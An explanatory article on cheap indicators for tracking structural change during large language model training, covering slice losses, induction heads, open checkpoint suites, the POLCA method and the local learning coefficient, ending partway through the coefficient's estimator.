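# Cheap Developmental Indicators for Large Training Runs

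## Training runs, checkpoints and what counts as a structural change

A developmental indicator is a number that researchers compute repeatedly while a model trains, in the hope that a change in the number marks a change in what the model computes or how it behaves. The most familiar is the model's average prediction error, which training teams plot anyway. Other candidates are the error on one chosen kind of text, scores on a few fixed test prompts, and statistics of the model's weights and internal activity. Large runs can last for weeks. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that base training of its 32-billion-parameter language model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs. During such a run, an indicator that takes little compute could show the team when to examine the model more closely.

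### How a language model trains

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, an optimizer adjusts the model's weights so that the actual next tokens get higher probability. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability p to the actual next token, the loss at that position is −ln p, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is one half and 4.6 nats when p is one in a hundred. A loss curve shows the average over many thousands of positions.

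Progress through a training run can be measured in steps or in tokens. A step is one update of the weights from one batch of text, and the token count is the number of tokens the model has processed so far. Tokens are the safer measure for comparing models, because batch sizes differ between runs. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used 2,097,152 tokens per step for all its models. For the OLMo 2 models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the totals in Ai2's *OLMo* code repository work out at about 2.1 million tokens per step for the 1B model (one billion parameters), 4.2 million for the 7B and 8.4 million for the 13B. By step 1,000, the 13B model has therefore processed about four times as many tokens as the 1B model.

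Most developers now continue training after pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then ran 100 billion tokens of midtraining on a smaller mix chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a short stage on long documents. Post-training then consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The data changes at each stage, so an indicator can jump when a new stage begins even if the model has formed no new internal structure.

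During training, the team periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights at that point. Most research on developmental indicators consists of analyzing these checkpoints afterward.

### What the average loss hides

Loss curves are smooth for most of training, but a model can change abruptly without disturbing the curve, because the loss is an average over many tokens. Suppose a new ability cuts the loss by 2 nats, a very large improvement, on one token in a thousand. The average falls by 0.002 nats, which the ordinary variation between batches can easily hide. Similarly, Trott's essay on training dynamics, *How a model got its weights*, points out that a model might learn grammar and word meaning together or at quite different times, and the average loss would not show which.

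Larger jumps can also disappear from the total loss curve if there are enough of them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that many S-shaped drops at different times add up to a smooth curve. When they split the loss by example and by direction of movement in weight space, sharp drops appeared in stretches where the total looked flat. Their method needs the whole series of checkpoints, so it reconstructs a run after the fact.

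### The induction circuit

The standard test case for abrupt internal change is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that together let a model continue a pattern from earlier in its context. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Take the sequence

A B C D A

where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens and the model must predict what follows the second A. At position 2, a previous-token head copies into the model's representation of B the information that the preceding token was A. At position 5, an induction head in a later layer searches for earlier positions that carry the mark "preceded by A". It finds position 2, attends to it, and raises the probability of the token there. The prediction is B.

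The rule works whatever A and B are, including random tokens that never occurred together in training, so the circuit is easy to test for. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying).

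"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined checkpoints from 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using long contexts. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. One-layer models, in which one head cannot build on the output of another, showed neither change.

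The average loss also showed a small bump, which is unusual. Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of arithmetic, for example, would be microscopic on the same curve. The change did not improve every prediction. In a passage where "Mrs" had twice preceded "Dursley", the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". The visible bump makes the induction circuit a convenient test case, but it may make an indicator look better than it is, since one that detects the most visible event in pretraining could still miss smaller ones.

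### Three claims that need separate evidence

Work on training dynamics often treats three claims as one: that an indicator moved, that a structural change happened, and that the indicator would have revealed the change during the run. Here, a structural change means a change in how the model computes its outputs, such as a new circuit forming. Evidence other than the indicator must confirm it, because otherwise any fluctuation in the indicator would count as a structural change.

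*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracked statistics of attention-head weights over 22 public checkpoints for each of two small Pythia models. One statistic changed as the induction circuit formed, and another changed only afterwards. Before the circuit formed, the statistics could not reliably identify the head that would become the previous-token head. They reflected a real structural change but would not have given advance warning of it.

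Whether an indicator signals a structural change during training depends on when it is measured. An online measurement uses only the data available so far in the run, while a retrospective one is made from checkpoints after training. Retrospective work can rely on hindsight in ways that are easy to overlook. A researcher may plot only the heads that turn out to be induction heads in the final model, smooth a curve using later points, or choose an alarm threshold after seeing where the event fell. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), for instance, scores intermediate checkpoints by how much of the final checkpoint's induction circuit they already contain. This is a sensible way to describe a run's history, but it can't be used during the run because the final checkpoint doesn't exist yet.

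*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) similarly classes earlier work that uses the local learning coefficient, a measure of how tightly the data constrain a model's weights, as retrospective detection. It also criticizes early-warning statistics proposed without lead times or false-alarm rates, and reports that its own early-warning indicator failed a confirmation test.

### What confirms a structural change

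The strongest evidence comes from intervening on the components in question. Researchers can ablate a head, removing its contribution while the model runs, and see what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models depended on induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) applied an ablation across checkpoints. Cutting the direct path from first-layer heads to the output barely affected the trained model, which kept 99.98% accuracy, but the same heads had helped reduce the loss earlier in training.

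*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that ablating a head in the final model shows that the behavior needs the head at that checkpoint, but not whether the circuit's formation produced the ability. To investigate this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend the current token's key (the vector that other positions match against) with the previous token's. A single layer could then do what had required two. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

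Attention patterns are weaker evidence of a structural change, but they are easier to collect and help identify candidate heads. Trott describes a study of how Pythia models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, two of the four heads in one layer began attending from "lamb" to "marinated" just as the model's judgments began to resemble human ones. Ablating the suspected heads hurt performance at each checkpoint except early in training, when the model could not yet do the task. The effect was smaller in larger models because several heads had overlapping functions, so a small ablation effect does not rule out a circuit.

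A sharp jump in behavior is the easiest evidence to gather, but alone it reveals little about the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues raise this doubt about their own main result. The underlying change may have been that the models became able to combine layers at all, which then led to induction heads and other mechanisms together.

### Open checkpoint suites

Outsiders can study these questions only because a few groups publish checkpoints from their training runs, in collections called open checkpoint suites. Pythia, which researchers led by the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2023, remains the most convenient. It has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with each size trained separately on two versions of the dataset. All models for a given version were trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: step 0, the powers of two from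 1 to 512, and every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

OLMo 2 trained for far longer, on about 4 trillion tokens for the 1B and 7B models. Ai2 says in its repository that checkpoints are available at least every 1,000 steps, but the public ones from early in the 1B run are 10,000 steps apart. Ai2 later filled the gap by rerunning the first 37,000 steps from the same starting weights and saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In the model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, Ai2 warns that the rerun is not identical to the original. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that ordinary reruns drift because computers round after every addition, so the last digits of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, which varies between hardware. Their 1B-class model avoids this drift, so anyone can replay any step exactly, and it comes with a checkpoint every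 100 steps.

Olmo 3 and Apertus both extend the public record of checkpoints through midtraining and post-training. Apertus is a Swiss project whose 8B and 70B models were trained on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). Its October 2026 successor adds major checkpoints from continued pretraining and one release for each post-training stage (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the spacing between checkpoints as about 4 billion tokens for Olmo 3 7B and about 210 billion for Apertus 8B.

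The last column below gives the number of checkpoints between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their models.

| Run | Length in tokens | Early spacing in tokens | Checkpoints in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 300 billion | powers of two up to 1.1 billion, then every 2.1 billion | 1 |
| OLMo 2 1B, original | 4 trillion | 21 billion | 0 |
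| OLMo 2 1B, early rerun | about 76 billion | 2.1 billion | 1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | 4.2 billion | 1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9 trillion | about 4 billion | 1 |
| Apertus 8B | 15 trillion | about 210 billion | 0 |

### What sparse checkpoints and single runs cost

With only one checkpoint in the window, a researcher can say that a circuit formed between two dates but very little about how, because abrupt and gradual changes look the same. Sometimes the researcher can't tell when the change began, either. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that OLMo 2 models could already copy a repeated label at step 10,000, the first checkpoint it examined. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, form within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3 pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. On Apertus, that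 point in training would come long before the first checkpoint after initialization.

Widely spaced checkpoints also make it harder to determine the order of events and to measure warning time. An alarm that came half a billion tokens before a circuit formed would appear simultaneous with it in every suite in the table. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* acknowledges this limitation in its Pythia results and would need finer checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000 to resolve it. Some researchers retrain a model to get more frequent checkpoints. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained the smallest Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps, accepting that the new run used a different data order and so was not the same as the one in the public suite.

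Most suites also offer only one run per configuration, so researchers cannot tell a regular pattern from an accident of the random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and the data order). *PolyPythias* (2025) partly fixes this by adding 45 runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. It found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Even with more seeds, if the induction circuit forms in every run of a suite, researchers cannot use that suite to estimate a false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the event in which the alarm fires.

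### Four tests for an indicator

The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should explain why training produces a model's faults, whereas they mostly treat the model as a finished object and patch the faults afterwards. It describes three abilities of increasing difficulty: predicting a property before the run ends, intervening during the run, and designing a training procedure that yields the property reliably. Scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and computing budget, already make it possible to predict loss, but there is no equally dependable way to predict capabilities, biases or safety-relevant behavior.

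The paper is an argument built on other people's results and tests no indicator itself. Its authors also grant that a curve fitted to past runs could predict a property without explaining it, and they would not count that as understanding. Someone in charge of an expensive run can afford to be less strict. A reliable signal would be worth logging even if nobody knew why it worked, provided it did well on four tests:

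- What has it detected? The indicator should have moved at a structural change that other evidence confirms, preferably in more than one run.
- How early does it move? The measure is lead time, the steps or tokens between the alarm and the event, with the alarm computed only from data available at that point.
- How often does it mislead? This covers false alarms as well as changes that the indicator misses.
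- What does it cost? The bill includes the computation for each reading, the number of readings, and any extra checkpoints the team has to store.

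## Loss on held-out slices of data

The cheapest way to see what the average loss hides is to report the loss separately for one part of the evaluation text. A held-out slice is a fixed set of texts or token positions that the team keeps out of training. If S is the slice, |S| the number of tokens in it and ℓᵢ(t) the loss on token i at step t, the slice loss is

L_S(t) = (1/|S|) Σ ℓᵢ(t), with the sum over all tokens i in S.

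The loss on a whole evaluation set is the average of its slice losses, weighted by each slice's share of the tokens. A 2-nat drop in the loss on a slice with 0.5% of the tokens appears in full on that slice's own curve but lowers the overall loss by only 0.01 nats.

Average loss is noisy on small slices. If the per-token losses within a slice have a standard deviation of 3 nats, their average has a standard error of 0.03 nats over 10,000 tokens and 0.3 nats over 100. Scoring the same tokens at every checkpoint removes much of this noise from comparisons between checkpoints, because hard tokens tend to stay hard.

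Developers report slice loss in several units. Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats, so a loss of 2.4 nats is a perplexity of about 11. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable.

### Steps in the loss of single tokens

Slicing held-out data can reveal changes that the overall loss hides, because tokens don't all improve at the same smooth rate. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual validation tokens while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, fell over a short interval and then leveled off. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the curve's midpoint as the token's learning time. The average of the fitted curves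 closely matched the smooth overall loss. Each token's loss also tended to fall at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, so a slice that is informative in one run has a fair chance of being informative in the next.

The order in which loss fell on different tokens gives some guidance on how to slice the held-out data. On average, loss fell first on tokens in books, papers and general web text, then on mathematics and factual material, and then on reasoning, question answering and code. It fell on frequent tokens before rare ones, and on tokens that the model could predict from a short context before those that needed hundreds of preceding tokens.

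This analysis is retrospective, since the fit uses the plateau after the drop as well as the one before it. Wang and colleagues examined only losses, so their results don't show whether the model's internal computation changed when a token's loss fell. An S-shaped curve also has only one step, so it poorly describes a token that depends on two skills learned at different times.

### Ways to cut the data

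The most common slices group text by source, such as English encyclopedia articles, Italian web pages or computer code. Loss on these slices shows which kinds of text the model is getting better at. It rarely identifies a particular circuit, because a drop in loss on code could come from learning syntax, indentation or the reuse of variable names.

A second approach is to split the loss by position in the context. The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many passages. The score is normally negative, and it becomes more negative as the model makes better use of earlier text. The subtraction cancels any improvement that helps both positions equally, such as better knowledge of word frequencies. The score should therefore reflect mechanisms that use the context, above all induction heads. Olsson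 and colleagues chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and found that other choices led to the same conclusions. They acknowledge that the score does not isolate any specific behavior, because it combines every way earlier text can help. The score would also become more negative if the model got worse at early positions, so a team should log both losses as well as the difference.

A team can also slice held-out tokens by n-gram statistics. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token from how often such runs occur in a corpus. The team can count n-grams in the training data before the run, then separate tokens that are predictable from the previous word from those that need longer runs, to see which kind of statistic the model currently relies on. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov,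 Levy and Bergen, 2025) gives the best reason to expect models to move through these statistics in a regular order. The study covers more than 1,400 saved checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and three different architectures. In all of them, the predictions overfitted to n-gram probabilities for increasing n as training went on. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word-level behavior. These findings concern the models' predictions, but work on the local learning coefficient has linked similar n-gram stages to internal changes in a two-layer transformer.

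The most targeted slices are synthetic. In one, a sequence of random tokens appears twice in a row. A model can't predict the tokens in the first copy, but if it has learned to copy, it should predict nearly all of those in the second. The copy advantage is the average loss on the first copy minus the average loss on the second. It stays near zero until the model learns to copy, and is meant to show when the induction circuit forms. A script can generate new sequences at any time, so leaked test data is not a concern.

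*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a loss of 12.61 nats on the first copy and 0.21 nats on the second, a copy advantage of 12.4 nats. Ablating five induction heads raised the second-copy loss to 7.65 nats. Ablating a larger group of heads that included those five nearly eliminated the advantage because the model stopped copying. The second-copy loss rose to 11.76 nats, while the first-copy loss hardly changed.

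The difference can still mislead, so here too a team needs to see both losses. In the same measurements, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model has a copy advantage of 17.2 nats, compared with 12.4 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Yet the larger model copies far better, with a second-copy loss of 0.41 nats against the small model's 7.33. The small model's advantage is high because its first-copy loss is 24.55 nats, when guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 10.8.

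A sharp fall in the second-copy loss shows that the model can copy, but not how it does so. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with an extra output component for copying. At 1.7 billion parameters, they copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, even though they had only 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), researchers penalized the usual induction attention pattern during training, but some models still learned to repeat random sequences by attending to neighboring positions. Both studies changed the architecture or the training objective. In a standard transformer, the induction circuit remains the likely explanation, but confirming it requires examining the attention heads.

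### The problem of choosing in advance

All of these slices depend on someone guessing beforehand which change will matter. Relying on one broad slice instead is risky, because models with nearly the same loss on it can differ widely in task accuracy. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four versions of a 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One version had no earlier training, and the other three had each first been trained on a different kind of symbolic data. Final perplexity on held-out text from the same source was 11.18 for the model with no earlier training and 11.07 for the one first trained on logical derivations, but their average accuracy on 17 language tasks was 77.3% and 87.4%, respectively. A third version, first trained on bracket-matching languages, also ended at a perplexity of 11.07 but averaged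 only 80.3% on the tasks.

Splitting the loss on a held-out slice by type of token can sometimes show why it changed. In *TAME* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on flawed medical advice but left out of the loss the tokens that contributed most to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Perplexity on held-out flawed answers rose. Either the models had failed to learn the medical material, or they had learned it without picking up the overconfident tone of the answers. Compared with a control run that left out random tokens, perplexity was 3.7 times as high on tokens that carried the tone and 1.3 times as high on medical content, which favors the second explanation. Some increase on the omitted tokens was inevitable, since the models weren't trained to predict them. The researchers also compared finished models and knew which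 distinction to look for.

Olsson and colleagues avoided choosing a topic by recording every checkpoint's losses on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They then used principal component analysis to reduce each checkpoint's list of losses to a point on a plane. A training run becomes a path on this plane, and a bend in the path suggests that the pattern of predictions has changed. Kangaslahti and colleagues tried to sort tokens into groups that improved for the same reason, which this plot does not do.

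### How POLCA finds hidden breakthroughs

Their method is POLCA, short for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. It starts from the idea that one example may depend on several skills, and that training may acquire each skill by moving the weights in a different direction. A model's weights are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves the point. POLCA works as follows:

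1. **Choose directions.** At regular intervals, POLCA finds the direction in which the training loss curves most sharply, ignoring directions already on the list. Mathematically, this is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Together the directions span a small subspace that should contain much of the training movement.
2. **Split each change in loss.** Between two neighboring checkpoints, POLCA multiplies the slope of an example's loss along a direction by the distance the model moved that way, then adds a correction for curvature. If the slope is −4 nats per unit and the model moves 0.1 units, the direction accounts for a drop of about 0.4 nats.
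3. **Add up the changes.** The running total gives one curve for each example and direction, which the paper calls the projected loss.
4. **Cluster the curves.** For each direction separately, a standard algorithm called HDBSCAN groups examples whose curves have similar shapes and sets outliers aside.
5. **Look for breakthroughs.** A breakthrough is the point where a curve's slope changes most. It counts as hidden if, on average across the cluster, it comes after the ordinary loss has flattened.

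Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested arithmetic, where the right answer was known, by training a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Clustering tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions of the answer, which the model learned at different times, but did not separate additions that carry a 1 from those that don't. In the best cluster, 51.4% of the tokens involved a carry, about what chance would give. The figure was 97.3% with POLCA and 79.2% with an older method that allocates changes in loss to individual weights. Clustering by ordinary loss produced no clusters with hidden breakthroughs after step 1,000, while 35.5% of the POLCA clusters had one.

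The 97.3% is somewhat inflated. It is the result for the best cluster across up to 50 directions, and the researchers used the correct labels to choose that cluster, whereas ordinary loss gave them only one clustering to choose from. They had also tuned the clustering settings on this task. But they could choose among 50 weights for the older method, so the extra choice does not explain the whole gap.

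For the English test, they trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and tracked its loss on 12,600 validation tokens. They began with 30 directions and kept the 26 along which the average loss fell. Of these, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the loss on these phrases moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases in lists along the same direction. Ordinary loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in training. The English results are weaker evidence than the arithmetic results because the researchers refined the descriptions by hand, and describing the text in a cluster doesn't show what changed inside the model. Counting any of these breakthroughs as a structural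 change would require an ablation.

### Could POLCA run during training?

Several steps of the published method require a finished run. POLCA collects directions from every stage of training, discards those along which the average loss rose between the first and last checkpoints, and clusters complete curves. The breakthrough test also compares each point with later ones, so an online version would report events with a delay.

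One alternative is to find the clusters in a pilot run and log their ordinary loss in the large one. The arithmetic results suggest that this would often fail. The loss on carry tokens looked smooth even after POLCA identified them, and the break was visible only along particular directions. Those directions are specific to one run's weights and would not transfer to a model with different starting weights.

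Random directions are more practical, since a team can choose them before training starts. In the arithmetic test they produced a cluster with 90.2% carries, close to the full method's result. But only 3.1% of their clusters had hidden breakthroughs, so they mostly missed late changes, which a team would most want POLCA to find.

The method is also hard to scale. Kangaslahti and colleagues say the main difficulties are the computation needed to find the Hessian directions and the need for frequent checkpoints. Their English run used checkpoints 200 steps apart, while most of Pythia's are 1,000 steps apart. With wider gaps, a local slope estimates the change in loss between checkpoints less accurately.

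Learning times may be easier to reuse. Wang and colleagues fitted the loss curves of training samples offline, then trained a 290-million-parameter model from scratch, favoring the samples whose loss they expected to fall most at each stage. The model reached a given validation loss about 1.12 times faster than the baseline. Information from earlier loss curves can therefore help choose data in a live run, at least at this small scale. Nobody has shown that slices chosen this way would reveal a new circuit.

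For now, POLCA is best used to generate ideas for slices. A team that learns from it that carrying is a separate skill can write a test for carrying. The team still has to choose its slices before the large run begins.

### What open runs log

Published training reports describe much simpler monitoring. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian-English model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. During pretraining, the team tracked perplexity on a fixed part of WikiText-2, a set of English Wikipedia articles, and on a matching set of Italian text. They also tracked accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both perplexities fell steadily while MMLU accuracy rose from about 25%, the level of random guessing, to about 55%. The curves show that training was working and that neither language was falling behind. They would be unlikely to reveal a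 particular new mechanism, and neither text set covers code or mathematics, whose combined share of the training data grew from 13% in the first phase to 39% in the third.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built finer measures, mainly to guide decisions about data. One is bits per byte on the correct answers to benchmark questions, which can improve while a small model's accuracy is still at chance. Another is masked perplexity, which is computed only on the difficult-to-learn tokens in real and synthetic chat conversations. This reduces dilution without requiring researchers to specify a skill, but they still have to choose the conversations and a rule for which tokens count as difficult.

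Marin, an open project that publishes its training logs and mistakes, tracked loss on a large part of Paloma during its 8-billion-parameter run. Paloma is a collection of evaluation texts divided into many domains, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and Reddit. The loss curves showed several sudden changes while the run was still going, but most turned out to have little to do with new abilities.

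### Learning rate, data mixture and contamination

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. When it is high, the weights fluctuate around better values, and lowering it reduces the loss quickly even if the model forms no new structure. Marin lowered the rate for a short period in every cycle of training and then restored it. At step 200,000 the team lengthened these periods from 1,000 to 2,000 steps. Loss fell on Wikipedia and general web text but rose markedly on Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. It rose because some of the evaluation texts always ended with a space, unlike the training data, and the longer periods of low learning rate had made the model assign even lower probability to those spaces. A team watching only Reddit, Twitter and 4chan could have mistaken the rise for the model getting worse at informal language.

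Changes in the data mixture make held-out loss just as hard to interpret. In the first cooldown, the long final lowering of the learning rate, Marin also switched to a mixture with more high-quality text. Loss on C4, a standard set of English web pages, rose sharply. In a later cooldown with a different source of web text, it fell. The team suspects that formatting differences were the cause but did not investigate. EngGPT2's third phase also combined a new data mixture with a falling learning rate, so the two effects cannot be separated in its perplexity curves. A team can make these losses easier to interpret by comparing checkpoints at the same learning rate, marking every planned change on the plots, and keeping slices of the same material in more than one format.

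Fixed slices can also help rule out a change in the model when the training loss shifts. Near step 190,000 of Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, the training loss jumped to a new level and stayed there, although the planned mixture had not changed. Held-out losses were unaffected. The team traced the jump to its shuffling method, which had left similar text grouped in long stretches.

Contamination occurs when evaluation text gets into the training data. It usually lowers the loss on that slice because the model has memorized the answers, and the drop can be mistaken for a new ability. Contamination can also raise the loss. During the same cooldown, the training mix included test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in a different format from the original. The model's loss on the original format, which puts calculations in special tags, rose sharply. Under the standard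 prompt, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. Marin had already changed its processing code to remove the test file, but the cluster was still using a cached copy of the old data.

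## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

A slice loss can reveal only changes in the model that affect the held-out text someone chose. The local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't depend on that choice, because it measures how the loss on ordinary training data responds to small changes in the weights. It is low when many such changes barely affect the loss. If a new circuit makes the model depend on weights that hardly mattered before, the LLC should rise, even while the average loss falls smoothly.

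The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models. For instance, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Much of classical statistics assumes this never happens and usually measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters. That number is misleading for models like these.

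### Volume near a minimum

Suppose w* is a local minimum of the loss L. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks toward zero, so does this volume, and Watanabe's theory gives the rate:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC at w*. The constant c depends on details such as how steep the loss is. The multiplicity m is a whole number, and when it is 1 the logarithmic factor disappears. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted Watanabe's coefficient, which describes a whole model class, to individual minima. They informally interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the permitted error is halved.

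A few small loss functions, each with its minimum at zero, show how the exponent behaves:

- For w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The length of that interval is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- For w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks it by a factor of about 3, compared with 10 for w².
- If the loss ignores a parameter completely, every nearby value qualifies however small ε is. The parameter contributes 0.
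- For (u+v)², only the sum of the two parameters matters. The low-loss region is a strip along the line u = −v with a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 for the pair.

When parameters contribute separate terms to the loss, their contributions to λ add. For example, three parameters with loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ have λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. This rule doesn't apply when the loss depends on a product of parameters. A network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, trained to output zero, has a loss proportional to u²v². Its low-loss region is a cross along the u and v axes, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

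The table compares the LLC with two simpler counts, the number of parameters and the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which POLCA also uses). Each nonzero eigenvalue corresponds to an independent direction in which the loss curves like a parabola.

| Loss | Parameters | Nonzero Hessian eigenvalues | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
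| w⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 (unused parameter) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (u+v)² | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u⁴ + v⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| u²v⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

Counting parameters gives the same result for w², w⁴ and an unused parameter. Counting nonzero Hessian eigenvalues gives the right result for (u+v)², but w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at its minimum, so the Hessian can't distinguish it from an unused parameter. It can't distinguish the last two rows either. The eigenvalues' size doesn't help, because making a parabola 100 times steeper changes c but not λ. For this reason, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) advise against picturing the LLC as the width of a basin in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

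The exponent also stays the same under a smooth, reversible change of coordinates, which stretches small volumes by a bounded factor and so again affects only c. Curvature, however, depends on the coordinates. In a network with ReLU neurons, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the Hessian without changing any prediction.

A low LLC means that a solution is simple for a particular model, which may have little to do with how simple the task is. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model that blends an identity function with a random lookup table. The lookup table has the lower LLC, with λ = 1/16 compared with λ = 1/2 for the identity function. They concede that the example is contrived and suspect that real networks behave more as one would expect. The LLC also depends on the data, so its value can change when the training mixture changes.

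### Free energy and abrupt transitions

SLT gives a reason to expect learning to happen in jumps. In Bayesian learning, the learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings, the posterior, and updates it as samples arrive. The free energy of a region W after n samples is

F_n(W) = −ln ∫_W exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

where L_n is the average loss on those samples and φ is the distribution the learner started with. A region with low free energy has high posterior probability. For a region around a minimum w*, Watanabe's formula is

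F_n ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n

plus terms that stay bounded as n grows. The λ ln n term follows from the volume law. The factor exp(−n × excess loss) is close to 1 where the excess loss is far below 1/n and close to 0 where it is far above. The integral therefore roughly measures V(1/n), which shrinks like n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ ln n.

The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalizes a high LLC. Since n grows much faster than ln n, the fit matters more as n increases. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 nats lower than solution A, but its LLC is higher by 20. B's advantage in fit is 0.01n and its complexity penalty is 20 ln n, and the two balance at about 19,800 samples. Ignoring the smaller terms, the posterior still favors A by about 1,100 to 1 at 19,000 samples, but favors B by more than 50,000 to 1 at 21,000. The learner therefore moves abruptly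 to a solution with lower loss and a higher LLC, even though the data arrives at a steady rate.

This is a result about Bayesian learning. Gradient descent follows a single set of weights, and no one has proved that it picks the region with the lowest free energy. Hoogland and colleagues apply the result to neural network training as an analogy, and note that even Bayesian learners can change in other ways. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) points to some experimental support from an earlier study of a toy network, in which loss fell as the LLC rose under both Bayesian updates and gradient descent, but only the Bayesian case has a mature explanation. A team that sees the LLC jump during a run can't conclude from the theory alone that the model has changed solutions.

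### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with billions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the weights at random, in a way that favors low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average. Their estimator is

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

The average E runs over settings near w*, drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|²)

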